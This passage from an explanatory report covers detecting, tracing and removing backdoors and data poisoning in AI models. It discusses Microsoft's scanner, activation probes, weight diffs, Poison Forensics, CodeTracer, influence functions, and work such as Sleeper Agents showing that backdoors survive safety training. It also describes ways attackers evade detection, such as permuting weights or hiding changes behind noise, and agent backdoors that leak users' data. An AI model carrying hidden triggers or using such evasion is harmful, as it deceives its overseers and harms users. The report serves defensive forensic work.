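The same paper presents Microsoft's own scanner, released in February 2026. The scanner needs no examples of the attack, no knowledge of the trigger or the response, and no further training of the model. It works as follows:

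1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, then lets the model write whatever it likes. It repeats this with 510 combinations of settings. Backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned examples, so their output often includes pieces of them.
2. It finds strings that keep recurring in this output.
3. It places each string in front of some ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the question, its answer becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from its usual one.
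4. It takes the ten strings with the strongest signs and compares the model's answers with and without each of them. If any string changes the answers enough, the scanner flags the model.

The scanner measures predictability by entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible next token. If a model chooses among four equally likely tokens, the entropy is 2 bits. If a trigger makes one token certain, the entropy falls to zero.

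The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors (88%) that produced a fixed response, and five of six that made a model write insecure code. For one of those five, the string it recovered was very different from the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The scanner gave no false alarms on 13 clean models.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still correctly clear all 13 about one time in 18. At that false-alarm rate, and with a 1% prior chance of a backdoor, a positive result would mean only about a 4% chance of one. The published test can't rule out that rate, nor can it rule out a rate of zero, which would make a positive result conclusive.

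In outside tests by Sun and colleagues, the released scanner flagged two of four models with trigger phrases and none of 18 models with poisoned tasks. Pieces of the planted content leaked from all 18, but there was no trigger phrase to find.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's central assumption, that poisoned examples leak out, on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples of the model's free writing had anything to do with the backdoor, and that sample would not have triggered it. The test used short samples rather than the full scanner, but the result suggests that leakage is weaker when the trigger is a topic or an attitude.

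Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner needs the model's files, works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses, and may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. Such a trigger is an authorized backdoor, so correctly detecting a backdoor doesn't prove that the model's integrity was compromised.

Other researchers are trying to reconstruct triggers that have a meaning, such as a date or a situation. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the tester already knew the harmful behaviour and was looking for its trigger. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model to output its own trigger. This training changes the model, so an investigator should do it only on a spare copy and then test the original with any trigger the copy produces.

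The investigator should also try a reconstructed trigger on a clean model of the same type before treating it as proof of a backdoor, because models can learn accidental shortcuts that behave like backdoors. Reese and colleagues call these "natural Trojans" and give the example of a classifier that links cows with grassy backgrounds. If the clean model reacts to the trigger the same way, the cause is probably a weakness that both models share.

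People may also fail to recognize reconstructed image triggers. In a 2024 competition, one TrojAI test team showed 100 people its reconstructions and asked them to pick the original trigger from eight options. For a clownfish, 92% chose correctly, but for an elephant-skin texture only 5% did, which is worse than guessing. An investigator explaining a finding to a court would do better to demonstrate the changed behavior than to rely on a picture of the trigger.

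### Inspecting internal activity

A model turns each input into long lists of numbers, layer by layer, before it produces an answer. A tester who has the model's weights can record these numbers and look for a pattern that appears when the trigger is present.

The simplest tool is a linear probe. The tester averages one layer's activations over many inputs that trigger the backdoor, averages them again over ordinary inputs, and subtracts the second average from the first to get a vector *w*. The score for a new input with activations *h* is the dot product *w* · *h*. A high score means the new input resembles the ones that trigger the backdoor.

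TrojAI's testers used probes on the internal activations of 40 language models with backdoors to distinguish inputs containing a trigger from ordinary ones. Using the best layer for each backdoor, the probes had an average AUC of 0.935. The testers also put the trigger's last word in the ordinary inputs, so that the probes could not succeed just by recognizing that word. The signal usually appeared within the first few layers.

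The average AUC was 0.998 when the testers trained the backdoor on examples in which the planted response came immediately after the trigger. It fell to 0.865 when the response could come anywhere after the trigger.

But the tester had to know the trigger to build the probe. Probes are therefore better for confirming a suspected trigger, or for monitoring a model in use, than for finding an unknown trigger.

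A tester who doesn't know the trigger might look for signs of the harmful behavior, but these can appear late in the model's layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a model that switches from English to French when it reads a nine-token Latin phrase. The model's developers had planted this harmless backdoor during pre-training for research. Probes that identify languages still classified the text as English through most of the later layers, even though the model was about to write in French. A defense that searched the middle layers for signs of French would have found none.

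Researchers also use sparse autoencoders, small networks that separate a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, one feature would correspond to the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied them to the same family of language-switching models and cautions that a feature that is active whenever the trigger appears may not cause the behavior. It may respond to the words themselves or reflect a language the model has already chosen. To find out, the tester has to change the feature and see whether the output changes.

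TrojAI's testers had less success with sparse autoencoders. They compared the features activated by a real trigger word, "playfully", with those activated by a harmless word, "talkative". The backdoored and clean models differed, but they differed in the same way on inputs without the trigger, so the testers couldn't conclude that they had found a backdoor feature.

### Classifiers trained on clean and backdoored models

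A tester can also train a program to recognize backdoored models from their weights. In what Reese and colleagues call weight analysis, the program calculates simple statistics for each layer, such as the average weight, the spread and the largest values, and learns which combinations are typical of backdoored models. The suspect model doesn't have to run, so the scan is fast and can't set off the backdoor.

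The table compares the AUC of weight analysis with that of trigger reconstruction on four types of model that TrojAI tested.

| Type of model | Weight analysis | Trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection in images | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Agents in a simulated environment, two rounds | 0.99 and 0.95 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Malware detection in Android apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detection of attackers' network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |

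Neither method was reliable for every type of model. Reese and colleagues judged trigger reconstruction arguably the more successful, especially as models grew. In a large model, many tiny changes can combine into a backdoor without making any one layer look unusual. Larger models also have more statistics for the classifier to learn from, so it needs more examples, each of which is an entire trained model.

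Many detectors did well only on the kind of model they were designed for. In the image rounds, detectors that did well in one round often did poorly on models from another. They were also sensitive to ordinary training choices, such as how long the developer trained the model. A hospital couldn't assume that a detector with an AUC of 0.99 on malware classifiers would work on the model that reads its scans.

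The official tests also favored backdoors that almost always work. The language model round included only backdoors with an attack success rate above 95%. The testers later ran the four best detectors, which had all scored perfectly, on a set that included 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, less reliable backdoors made much less difference, and the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05.

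This matters because a backdoor that works one time in five can still be very harmful. If an attacker's trigger reaches a coding agent 20 times and the attempts are independent, such a backdoor has about a 99% chance of working at least once.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes an attempt to read triggers from a model's weights without training a classifier. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weights indicate that it belongs to a trigger. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger. The researchers fixed the method before they created these backdoors, so they couldn't have adjusted it to fit them.

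The researchers then simulated an attacker who knew which weights the calculation used and arranged the change to avoid them. Detection fell from 14 of 14 to none of 16. The backdoors still worked every time in the eight models where the researchers hid the change behind random noise.

TrojAI ended without a dependable test for large language models. Its final report calls these models an unsolved security problem and lists models with more than 7 billion parameters, reasoning models and agents among the areas it didn't cover. Companies now want to check these kinds of models most.

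### How far to trust published rates

Most published results come from the people who invented the method and chose the attacks to test it on. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers evaluate backdoor defenses in 183 papers. The defenses include methods for blocking or removing backdoors as well as detecting them.

Researchers had tested more than 73% of the defenses on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. They had tested only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a larger and more realistic collection. The newest of the five attacks they used most often dated from 2021. Only nine of the papers measured how well the attacks were hidden.

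Most of the papers also didn't discuss what happens when someone uses the defense on a clean model. Without that information, an operator can't estimate how often the defense will raise false alarms or know whether it will damage a clean model.

The review's introduction says that researchers "almost never" test defenses against attackers who know about them, but its own count finds that about 58% of papers consider such an attacker. Either way, a large share of defenses have no published result against an attacker trying to avoid them. The drop from 14 of 14 to none of 16 shows how much such a test can change the results.

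Abad and colleagues also ran nearly 2,800 successful experiments with a selection of defenses. Several worked well on the simpler images but failed on ImageNet, where only Metasift nearly eliminated the attacks while keeping the model accurate. The others left the backdoor working or ruined the model's accuracy. These experiments used only image models, so they are more relevant to a hospital's scan reader than to a chatbot, though medical scans are very different from digits or everyday photographs.

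An investigator can test the scanner before relying on it, to get detection and false-alarm rates that are more relevant than those measured on somebody else's models. The hospital's supplier could take clean models of the same design, plant harmless backdoors in some of them, and count how many of the altered models the scanner finds and how many clean ones it flags. This would take a lot of computing time for a large model, and the results would be a poor guide to how well the scanner detects attacks unlike the ones the supplier planted.

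### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may close some of these gaps, but testing has a mathematical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be found efficiently.

The more general result in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" is that a dishonest developer can backdoor any classifier so that a tester who can only send queries can't distinguish it from the original. Except with negligible probability, the tester can't find a single input on which the two disagree. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. The backdoor activates only on an input that carries a valid signature, so finding such an input by experiment would be as hard as forging the developer's signature.

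A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, a number that sets the strength of the cryptography. "Can't distinguish" means that, for every such test, the chance of flagging the backdoored model and the chance of flagging the clean one differ by an amount that shrinks faster than 1/*n*ᶜ for any constant *c* as *n* grows. The invented test's detection rate and false-alarm rate would therefore be almost equal, so a result would leave the prior almost unchanged.

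Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result, which holds even when the tester has the weights and the training data. It applies to certain simple networks in which the developer draws some weights at random and trains only the rest. A dishonest developer can choose the "random" weights so that they contain a backdoor but still look random to the tester. For one such type of network, the proof assumes that continuous learning with errors, a problem related to the mathematics behind some modern encryption, is hard to solve.

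Nobody has proved the stronger result for the large networks that companies use. The general construction adds a signature check to the model, which someone with access to the weights might notice. Both results also assume an attacker who controls how the model is made, such as a dishonest contractor. They don't show that someone who only poisons web pages could create a backdoor of this kind. Most backdoors in the detection studies were much cruder, and the better tests found many of them.

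The theorem does rule out a general certificate of safety based on queries alone. A vendor can truthfully say that a model passed tests for particular kinds of backdoor, but not that queries have shown it has no backdoors.

It also assumes that the tester has no trusted original. If someone added such a backdoor to the stored weights, a hash saved beforehand would still reveal the change.

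## Tracing the change to its source

Testing can show that a model has a backdoor, but not how the backdoor got there or who is responsible. Investigators often start with weaker evidence, such as a single bad answer. If the hospital's scan reader misses a tumor that any radiologist would have seen, someone may have tampered with the model, or it may have made an ordinary mistake.

### Ruling out other explanations

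Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to consider from the start that the model may have worked as designed and still done harm. For each of the main explanations, the table gives an observation that would rule it out or make it very unlikely.

| Explanation | Observation that counts against it |
|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | A model trained the same way without the suspect data makes the same error |
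| Tampered weights | The weights in memory match a hash that the developer saved when training ended |
| Swapped model | Deployment records or attestation show that the approved version produced the output |
| Prompt injection | The error remains after the investigator removes all outside text from the recorded input |
| Corrupted document store | The error remains when the model uses a trusted earlier copy of the store, or none |
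| Drift | The model now fails on old inputs that it used to get right |
| A sound model that simply erred | A known-good version seldom makes the error on the same input, while the suspect model usually does |

The simplest test is to give the recorded input to both the suspect model and a known-good version, with the same settings, system prompt and documents. If both make the error, the cause is probably the input, the documents or an ordinary weakness in the model, although someone may have poisoned the data before the developer saved the "good" copy. If only the suspect model makes the error, something about it has changed, and the approval record should show whether anyone authorized the change. Because a chatbot's answers vary, the investigator has to repeat the test on one and compare how often each version fails.

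A change in a model can have more than one cause. In experiments by Boisvert and colleagues, prompt injection against one agent produced the poisoned data that corrupted another.

### Working back from a wrong answer

If the evidence points to poisoning, the next task is to find the poisoned examples. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, introduced a way to do this starting from a single wrong answer. The investigator needs the model, all its training data and the input that produced the error. Instead of looking for poison directly, the method keeps discarding innocent examples:

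1. For each training example, a program estimates how the model's weights would shift if the model forgot that example.
2. It divides the examples into two groups, putting those with similar effects together.
3. For each group, it trains a copy of the model to forget the group while still answering correctly on everything else.
4. It gives each copy the input that caused the error. If a copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original model was, the forgotten group wasn't needed for the error, and the program discards it.
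5. It divides the remaining examples again and continues until it can discard no more.

The program measures confidence by the loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the wrong answer. In one attack on a model that classifies small photographs, the average loss was 0.61, or a probability of about 54%. Forgetting a group without poison lowered the loss to 0.39, or about 68%. Forgetting a group that contained poison raised it to 8.81, or about 0.015%, so the error practically disappeared.

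Shan and colleagues tested the method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 wrong answers for each. At least 98.4% of the examples it identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. Each search took between two minutes and three and a half hours. The method did not attribute to poisoning any of the ordinary mistakes they tried, or any of the errors they caused by manipulating an intact model's input.

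These models classified images or malware, and in the standard backdoor tests the attacker had poisoned 10% of the training data, a much larger share than an attacker needs for a language model. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to models that several organizations train together without pooling their data. An earlier version of their paper reports that the original method performed worse when the training data was unbalanced.

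### Tracing insecure code

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, studied models that complete programmers' code. Their method, CodeTracer, needs only the fine-tuning data and a report of one malicious completion. It works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the malicious completion and writes a "fingerprint", a structured description of what makes the code unsafe and how someone might disguise it.
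2. A program divides every training file into functions, compares them with the malicious code, and keeps the 500 files that contain the closest matches.
3. A language model reads each of those files and judges whether it contains the same unsafe behavior.

Gao and colleagues tried eight attacks with each of three kinds of insecure code. They mixed 80,000 clean files with 20 poisoned ones, or 140 for one of the attacks. CodeTracer missed 3% or less of the poisoned files in every test. Tracing one completion took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. Removing the flagged files from the training data cut the attacks' success rates from between 17% and 89% to at most 3%.

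The paper's false-alarm rate of 0.00 is rounded. CodeTracer wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 clean files per test. It typically flagged about 20 poisoned files and 40 clean ones, so accusing whoever wrote a flagged file would have been wrong two times out of three. Throwing away 40 good files out of 80,000 does little harm, so the method is much better suited to cleaning a dataset than to assigning blame. In a test with 8 million clean files, CodeTracer missed at most 2% of the poison, but the paper doesn't report how many clean files it flagged.

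CodeTracer also never examines the model. It finds files that resemble the bad output, and might find them even if an edit to the weights was the real cause. To show that the files were responsible, the investigator has to retrain without them and check whether the behavior disappears.

In the same tests, Shan and colleagues' method missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files. Gao and colleagues explain that attackers design poisoned code to look harmless, so it doesn't form a separate group. Gao and colleagues were testing a competitor's method on a problem it wasn't built for, but the result is a good reason not to quote the 2022 accuracy figures in a case about a code model.

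### Estimating the influence of one example

An influence estimate is a calculation of how much one training example moved a particular output. The direct way to measure this is to retrain the model without the example and compare, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of examples. An influence function approximates the result from the finished model:

influence(*z*, *z*′) = ∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

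Here *z* is the training example, *z*′ is the output under investigation, and *L* is the model's loss on each. The gradient, ∇*L*, lists how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. If the two gradients point the same way, training on the example probably made the output more likely. *H* corrects for the model being more sensitive to some combinations of weights than to others. It is a table with one row and one column for every weight. For a model with a billion weights it would have 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to replace it with something much simpler.

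Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues checked whether these approximations find the right examples in *Under the Influence* (2026). They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others after removing the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. If only the model trained on all the data learned the pattern or fact, it must have learned it from the removed sentences. They then counted how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores were among those removed.

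The results depended heavily on what the model had learned. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the pattern. For sentences like "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, although an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, the best result was 35%. Many of the other sentences were related to the answer, such as one that mentioned Paris but not France. These interest researchers but would be poor evidence against whoever supplied them, and Sindlinger and colleagues warn of "unwarranted blame".

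These were small models, and *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that the gap between the most influential passages and those that state the fact narrows as models grow. Another problem is more serious for poisoning cases. If 250 documents taught a model its backdoor, the backdoor will probably work just as well without any one of them, so the true influence of each document is close to zero. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) acknowledges that influence functions may miss groups like this. Its researchers checked their estimates by training 270 models with different groups of data removed, which was possible only because each model had just 67 million parameters.

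Methods that need less computation drop *H* and compare gradients directly. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight advanced chips. They also tested their method on models fine-tuned on insecure code. Such training can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, so searching the data for text similar to those answers would find nothing. For each of two models, the researchers compared the gradients of its harmful answers with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure pieces of code. The AUC for telling insecure code from secure code was 0.865 for one model but only 0.604, slightly better than guessing, for the other. The researchers use the scores only to rank examples, so a high score doesn't measure how much an example contributed.

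Gradient methods can fail to find poisoned fine-tuning examples. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test with 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned, in which the clean and poisoned examples looked very similar. Gradient methods did poorly, while a method that used the model's internal representations of the text identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. An investigator should try more than one method and treat the top-ranked examples as leads.

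### Comparing weights with a known-good version

An investigator who has no training data can still subtract the weights of a known-good version from those of the suspect model. If the developer never approved an update, any difference needs explaining. Usually, though, somebody has fine-tuned the model legitimately, which also changes the weights. *SilentCall* (2026) describes tests in which poisoned models had weights that differed more from the original's than those of models trained the same way on clean data. To use this comparison, the investigator has to know how the suspect model was trained and repeat the process on clean data.

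A more informative approach is to ask what the change means. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared backdoored models of 4 billion parameters with the original model. Their best method works as follows:

1. It subtracts the original weights from the suspect's in each table that writes information into the model's main stream of calculations. The result is Δ*W*.
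2. It breaks Δ*W* into simple parts, Δ*W* = Σ σᵢ*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ. In each part, *v*ᵢ is a pattern of internal activity, *u*ᵢ is what the model now adds when that pattern appears, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect.
3. It translates the strongest *u*ᵢ into a ranked list of words. If the backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top.

A word describing the backdoor appeared in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers knew which word to look for, but an investigator would have to notice it in many lists of unrelated words.

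Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained harmless models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A related method that searches for triggers ranked the trigger as highly in these models as in the compromised ones. Finding an odd phrase in the weights therefore shows only that the phrase was in the training data. The investigator still has to type it in and see whether the model misbehaves.

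An attacker can also interfere with the comparison by rearranging the model's internal units. This doesn't alter what the model computes, but it makes the weights look different everywhere and can hide the real change. Comparing the two models' outputs avoids this problem, but the attacker can defeat that too by training the model to behave exactly like the original on ordinary text. None of the methods tested resisted both kinds of evasion, so it makes sense to compare both weights and outputs.

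Tracing a change to its source depends on having the right original weights. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a monitor that looks for inputs that activate whatever fine-tuning changed. In one test, it detected the backdoors in all five models when the researchers subtracted the original weights. Without the subtraction, it worked perfectly on two of the models but did no better than chance on another. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* notes that even with the original weights, the monitor can detect only behaviors that appear in the data used to calibrate it.

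Investigators also cannot determine intent from a model's weights. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2026 paper on examining altered models, calls its score for unusual weights "a structural statistic, not a probability of malicious intent". A report should use similarly careful wording.

### Reading a random sample

If automated methods fail, an investigator may read some of the training data. Suppose an attacker has planted 250 poisoned documents among 10 million, and a team reads 100,000 chosen at random, or 1%. Each poisoned document has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all 250 are left out is about 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8%, so the team has a 92% chance of reading at least one.

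If the same 250 documents are among a billion, the team's sample covers only 0.01% of the data, and the chance that it includes at least one of them falls to about 2.5%. For a 95% chance, the team would have to read almost 12 million documents. Reading even the original 100,000 would take one person about 42 working weeks at a minute each.

The reader must also recognize the poison. If it looks as ordinary as it did in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, and the reader notices only one poisoned document in ten, the 92% chance falls to 22%. A sample with nothing suspicious in it is therefore weak evidence that a large dataset is clean. Narrowing the search helps much more than reading faster. If the investigator can use keywords, sources or dates to cut the billion documents to 10 million without losing the poisoned ones, the chance of coming across one returns to 92%.

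### Finding the person responsible

Even a perfect list of poisoned examples doesn't identify the attacker. Shan and colleagues say that assigning blame requires reliable provenance records and confirmation by a person. If the hospital's supplier traces the missed tumors to 60 images from one contractor, the contractor may have planted them, bought them from someone else, or been hacked. The supplier may also have mislabeled their source.

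The rest of the work is ordinary forensics. For a poisoned web page, investigators try to establish who controlled the site on the day the developer collected it, which may require records from the company that hosted it. For altered weights, they use the storage log to find the account, the login record to find the device, and other evidence, such as door records or interviews, to identify the person. If the password was stolen, the account won't identify the person who used it. Jia and colleagues' method can trace an attack to one participant in a shared training project, such as a hospital, but it can't show which employee was responsible or whether an outsider had taken over the hospital's computers.

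An attacker might also try to frame an innocent data supplier by creating an error designed to make the tracing method blame them. Shan and colleagues call this a "false flag" attack. Gao and colleagues assume that users report malicious completions honestly, and recommend that a person screen the reports. An investigator should reproduce the bad output on a preserved copy of the model before tracing it, and should be suspicious if the evidence points neatly to a rival of whoever reported the problem.

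### Stating confidence in a report

A court or insurer will probably want a single answer, but the investigator's evidence is usually stronger for some parts of the story than for others. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend grading each claim separately. Suppose someone used an employee's account at the hospital's supplier to fine-tune the scan reader on bad examples. The report might grade its claims like this:

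| Claim | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The weights changed between May 2 and May 9 | Two saved hashes differ | Established |
| Nobody approved the change | The approval records, which another team also holds, contain no matching entry | High |
| The change made the model miss tumors | The old version finds the tumor in 48 of 50 test scans; the new version finds it in 9 | High |
| The bad examples caused the change in behavior | Three models retrained without them all find the tumors again | High |
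| The employee's account started the training job | The access log, which the employee could have edited | Medium |
| The employee was using the account | Nothing except the account name | Not established |

A whole story is less likely to be true than any uncertain part of it. If there is a 95% chance that the change caused the missed tumors, an 80% chance that the account made the change, and a 50% chance that the employee was using it, the chance that all three are true is 38%, provided that each figure was estimated as if the earlier claims were true. Percentages like these usually look more exact than they are. An investigator should give a number only if it is based on a measured error rate, preferably from tests on similar models, and otherwise use words that the report defines. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the field has no agreed vocabulary for this and no agreed standards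 of evidence.

They also describe influence estimates, weight comparisons and backdoor checks as "forensic indicators rather than automatic proof of causality". An opposing expert will ask how often the method is wrong, whether it has worked on models of this size, and whether someone else can repeat the result. Retraining without the suspect examples, or restoring the old weights and replaying the same inputs, is easier to defend than an influence score, because a judge can understand the experiment and another laboratory can repeat it. The report should include the settings, the number of runs and any tests that failed.

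The report should also list the explanations the investigator couldn't rule out and the evidence that would settle them. If the supplier refused to provide its training data, for example, the report should say that nobody examined the data. "We found no evidence of poisoning" would be true, but a reader could easily take it to mean that someone had checked the data.

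## Containing the harm and restoring a trustworthy model

Tracing a change to its source can take months, but the hospital has to protect patients from the day it suspects that its scan-reading model has been compromised. It can stop using the model without knowing the cause, though it needs to know much more before it puts a model back into use.

### The order of the response

CoSAI's incident response framework separates containment, which limits the damage, from eradication and recovery, which remove the cause and return the system to use. For an altered model, the work falls into seven steps:

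1. Restrict what the model can do: disconnect its tools, limit the requests it accepts, and have a person approve risky actions.
2. Withdraw the model or replace it with a safe saved copy, after preserving the running one's state if there is time.
3. Revoke access by replacing any passwords and keys the attacker may have used, and close the route they took.
4. Find every copy of the model and every model derived from it.
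5. Restore a sound model.
6. Revalidate it by repeating the original attack and testing its normal work.
7. Return it to service in stages, and watch it more closely than before.

If an intruder may still have access, engineers should revoke it before they load a replacement model, because the intruder could alter the replacement too.

Meghnagi and colleagues recommend preparing several levels of restriction for each system and practicing how to apply them. A company that can cut an agent off from one connected system within minutes may not have to shut down the whole service. Someone also needs the authority to act. In CoSAI's sample division of duties, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer carries it out, and lawyers advise.

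A replacement that shares a base model or training data with the suspect model may contain the same backdoor, so it should come from a different base model and different data. For the hospital, the safest substitute is to have a radiologist do the model's work.

CoSAI advises that every playbook, meaning a prepared plan for one type of incident, should include steps for containment and recovery, but its sample playbook for poisoned training data includes neither. In the sample, a program scans the dataset for unusual patterns or labels, then a person reviews the scores and judges whether poisoning is likely. The scan could easily miss documents that look as ordinary as those of Hu and colleagues.

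CoSAI's playbook for malicious entries in an agent's memory is a better starting point for a poisoning playbook. Under it, staff isolate the session, delete or relabel the bad entries, and retrain or reset the agent if the attack affected its planning. A poisoning playbook needs similar steps for the dataset and every model trained on it.

### Finding copies and derivatives

The owner can search by hash to find exact copies of the altered file on other servers and in backups, but this will miss versions that someone has compressed, merged with an adapter, or fine-tuned further. To find those, the owner needs records of which model each one came from, such as bills of materials. If the owner published the model, other people may have built on it without keeping such records.

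Further training doesn't make a derivative safe, as the evidence on clean fine-tuning shows. The owner should treat each derivative as compromised until there is a specific reason to trust it, such as a record that it branched off before the change.

### Four ways to restore a model

| Method | Cost | Speed | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to a known-good version | Low, apart from lost improvements | Minutes to hours | Whether the saved copy predates the compromise |
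| Retrain from cleaned data | Very high for a large base model, moderate for fine-tuning | Hours to months | Whether enough poison remains to recreate the behavior |
| Train or edit the behavior out | Usually much lower than full retraining | Seconds to days | Whether the behavior is gone in every situation, and what else changed |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Low at first, but it continues for as long as the model runs | Hours to days | What the filter misses, since the model is still compromised |

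The speeds are approximate and depend on the size of the model. A customer that rents a model can usually only filter it or switch to another, because the provider controls the other options.

### Returning to an earlier version

If someone edited the stored weights last week and the supplier has a trusted copy from last month, restoring that copy solves the problem. The method fails when nobody knows the date of the compromise. If the supplier saves a version every month and the change is equally likely to have happened at any time in the past nine months, a version from three months ago has only a one-in-three chance of predating it. Going back nine months would be safer, but the hospital would lose nine months of improvements.

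If a model was compromised by poisoned data, a clean version is one saved before the developer first trained on that data, which may be long before anyone saw a bad answer. If the poison was in the base model's training data, every version the supplier saved may be affected. If the supplier restores a clean version but repeats its fine-tuning on the same poisoned examples, it will probably recreate the backdoor.

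Investigators who know a backdoor's trigger can find when the backdoor appeared by testing the middle saved version first and halving the range after each test. Nine versions need at most four rounds of tests, if the backdoor remained in every later version. If investigators don't know the trigger, they should restore a version saved before the attacker could first have had access, which may have been well before the first suspicious login.

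### Retraining from cleaned data

Retraining from scratch removes the influence of any example the developer leaves out, but finding enough of the bad ones is difficult. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes tests in which manipulated examples made up 1% of the training data. The harmful effects remained even when the researchers removed 80% of those examples and retrained. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, explain that the new model learns the trigger from the poisoned examples left in the data.

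Findings by Souly and colleagues suggest that a high removal rate can be misleading, because a small number of poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. If an attacker planted 1,000 documents and the developer removed 75% of them, 250 would remain, enough for the simple backdoor in those experiments. Automated screening had the same problem when Boisvert and colleagues tested it on recordings of web browsing. The best of four screening models caught 69% of 1,242 poisoned examples, which would leave more than 370. In their earlier test, the attack began to work at 225.

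A developer who knows which contractor, website or period the poison came from can therefore do better by discarding everything from that source, including examples that look harmless, though this loses some good data. If the poison entered only during fine-tuning, the developer can also start again from the base model, which takes far less computation than repeating pre-training.

### Early attempts to train the behavior out

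In the Anthropic research mentioned earlier, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, January 2024), a backdoor survived standard safety training. A later paper that year tested machine unlearning, a more targeted approach that adjusts a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods against attacks that lowered a model's overall accuracy, attacks that changed its answers to chosen inputs, and backdoors. They gave the methods every poisoned example, which is more than a real investigator could expect to have. No method worked against every attack, and the researchers concluded that unlearning had limited benefit over retraining.

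They also devised a test for traces that remain after unlearning. Before training, they added a small random pattern ξ to some of the inputs and kept a record of it. Afterward, they calculated the gradient *g*, which describes how the model's loss would change if each part of the original input changed. They then compared the two:

*I* = (*g* · ξ) / (ε‖*g*‖)

Here ε is the size of the random changes. If unlearning has completely removed the altered inputs' influence on the model, *g* is unrelated to ξ and *I* averages zero. A positive average shows that some influence remains. This test works well for comparing unlearning methods, but it can't confirm the removal of a real attacker's poison, because nobody recorded a pattern in advance.

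Other results were mixed. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that one method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed a simple backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the poisoned data. It failed completely against another kind of manipulation and noticeably reduced the model's accuracy. Schoepf and Foster developed a version that cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. According to *MUBox* (2025), success still varied widely with the type and setting of the attack. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing methods quickly become less effective when investigators have found less than 80% of the manipulated data.

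### Fine-tuning on clean data

The simplest remedy is to fine-tune the model on clean examples to try to undo the effect of the bad ones. Boisvert and colleagues tried this on agents with a backdoor that leaked users' data. After they trained the agents on thousands of clean examples, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time in a customer service test and 100% of the time in web browsing. The browsing agent's clean examples came from its original dataset with the poison removed.

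The researchers had poisoned 50% of the customer service agent's training data and 25% of the browsing agent's, much more than the attack needed, so these backdoors may have been unusually hard to remove. But in a second experiment, they started with only 5% poisoning and then used reinforcement learning to reward the agent for completing ordinary tasks. Its success rate at those tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%.

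Both results make sense because clean examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't penalize the model for how it behaves when the trigger appears. An operator who sees the model improving at its job could easily think the repair has worked.

### Removing a backdoor with a known trigger

Investigators who have found the trigger can add it to ordinary questions and train the model to answer them normally. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) compared this approach with several others on two 4-billion-parameter models, each planted with six backdoors. Some backdoors made the model insult the user or refuse a harmless request, and others made it insert a secret key into code. The table gives the average attack success rate after each repair.

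| Repair | Needs the trigger? | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
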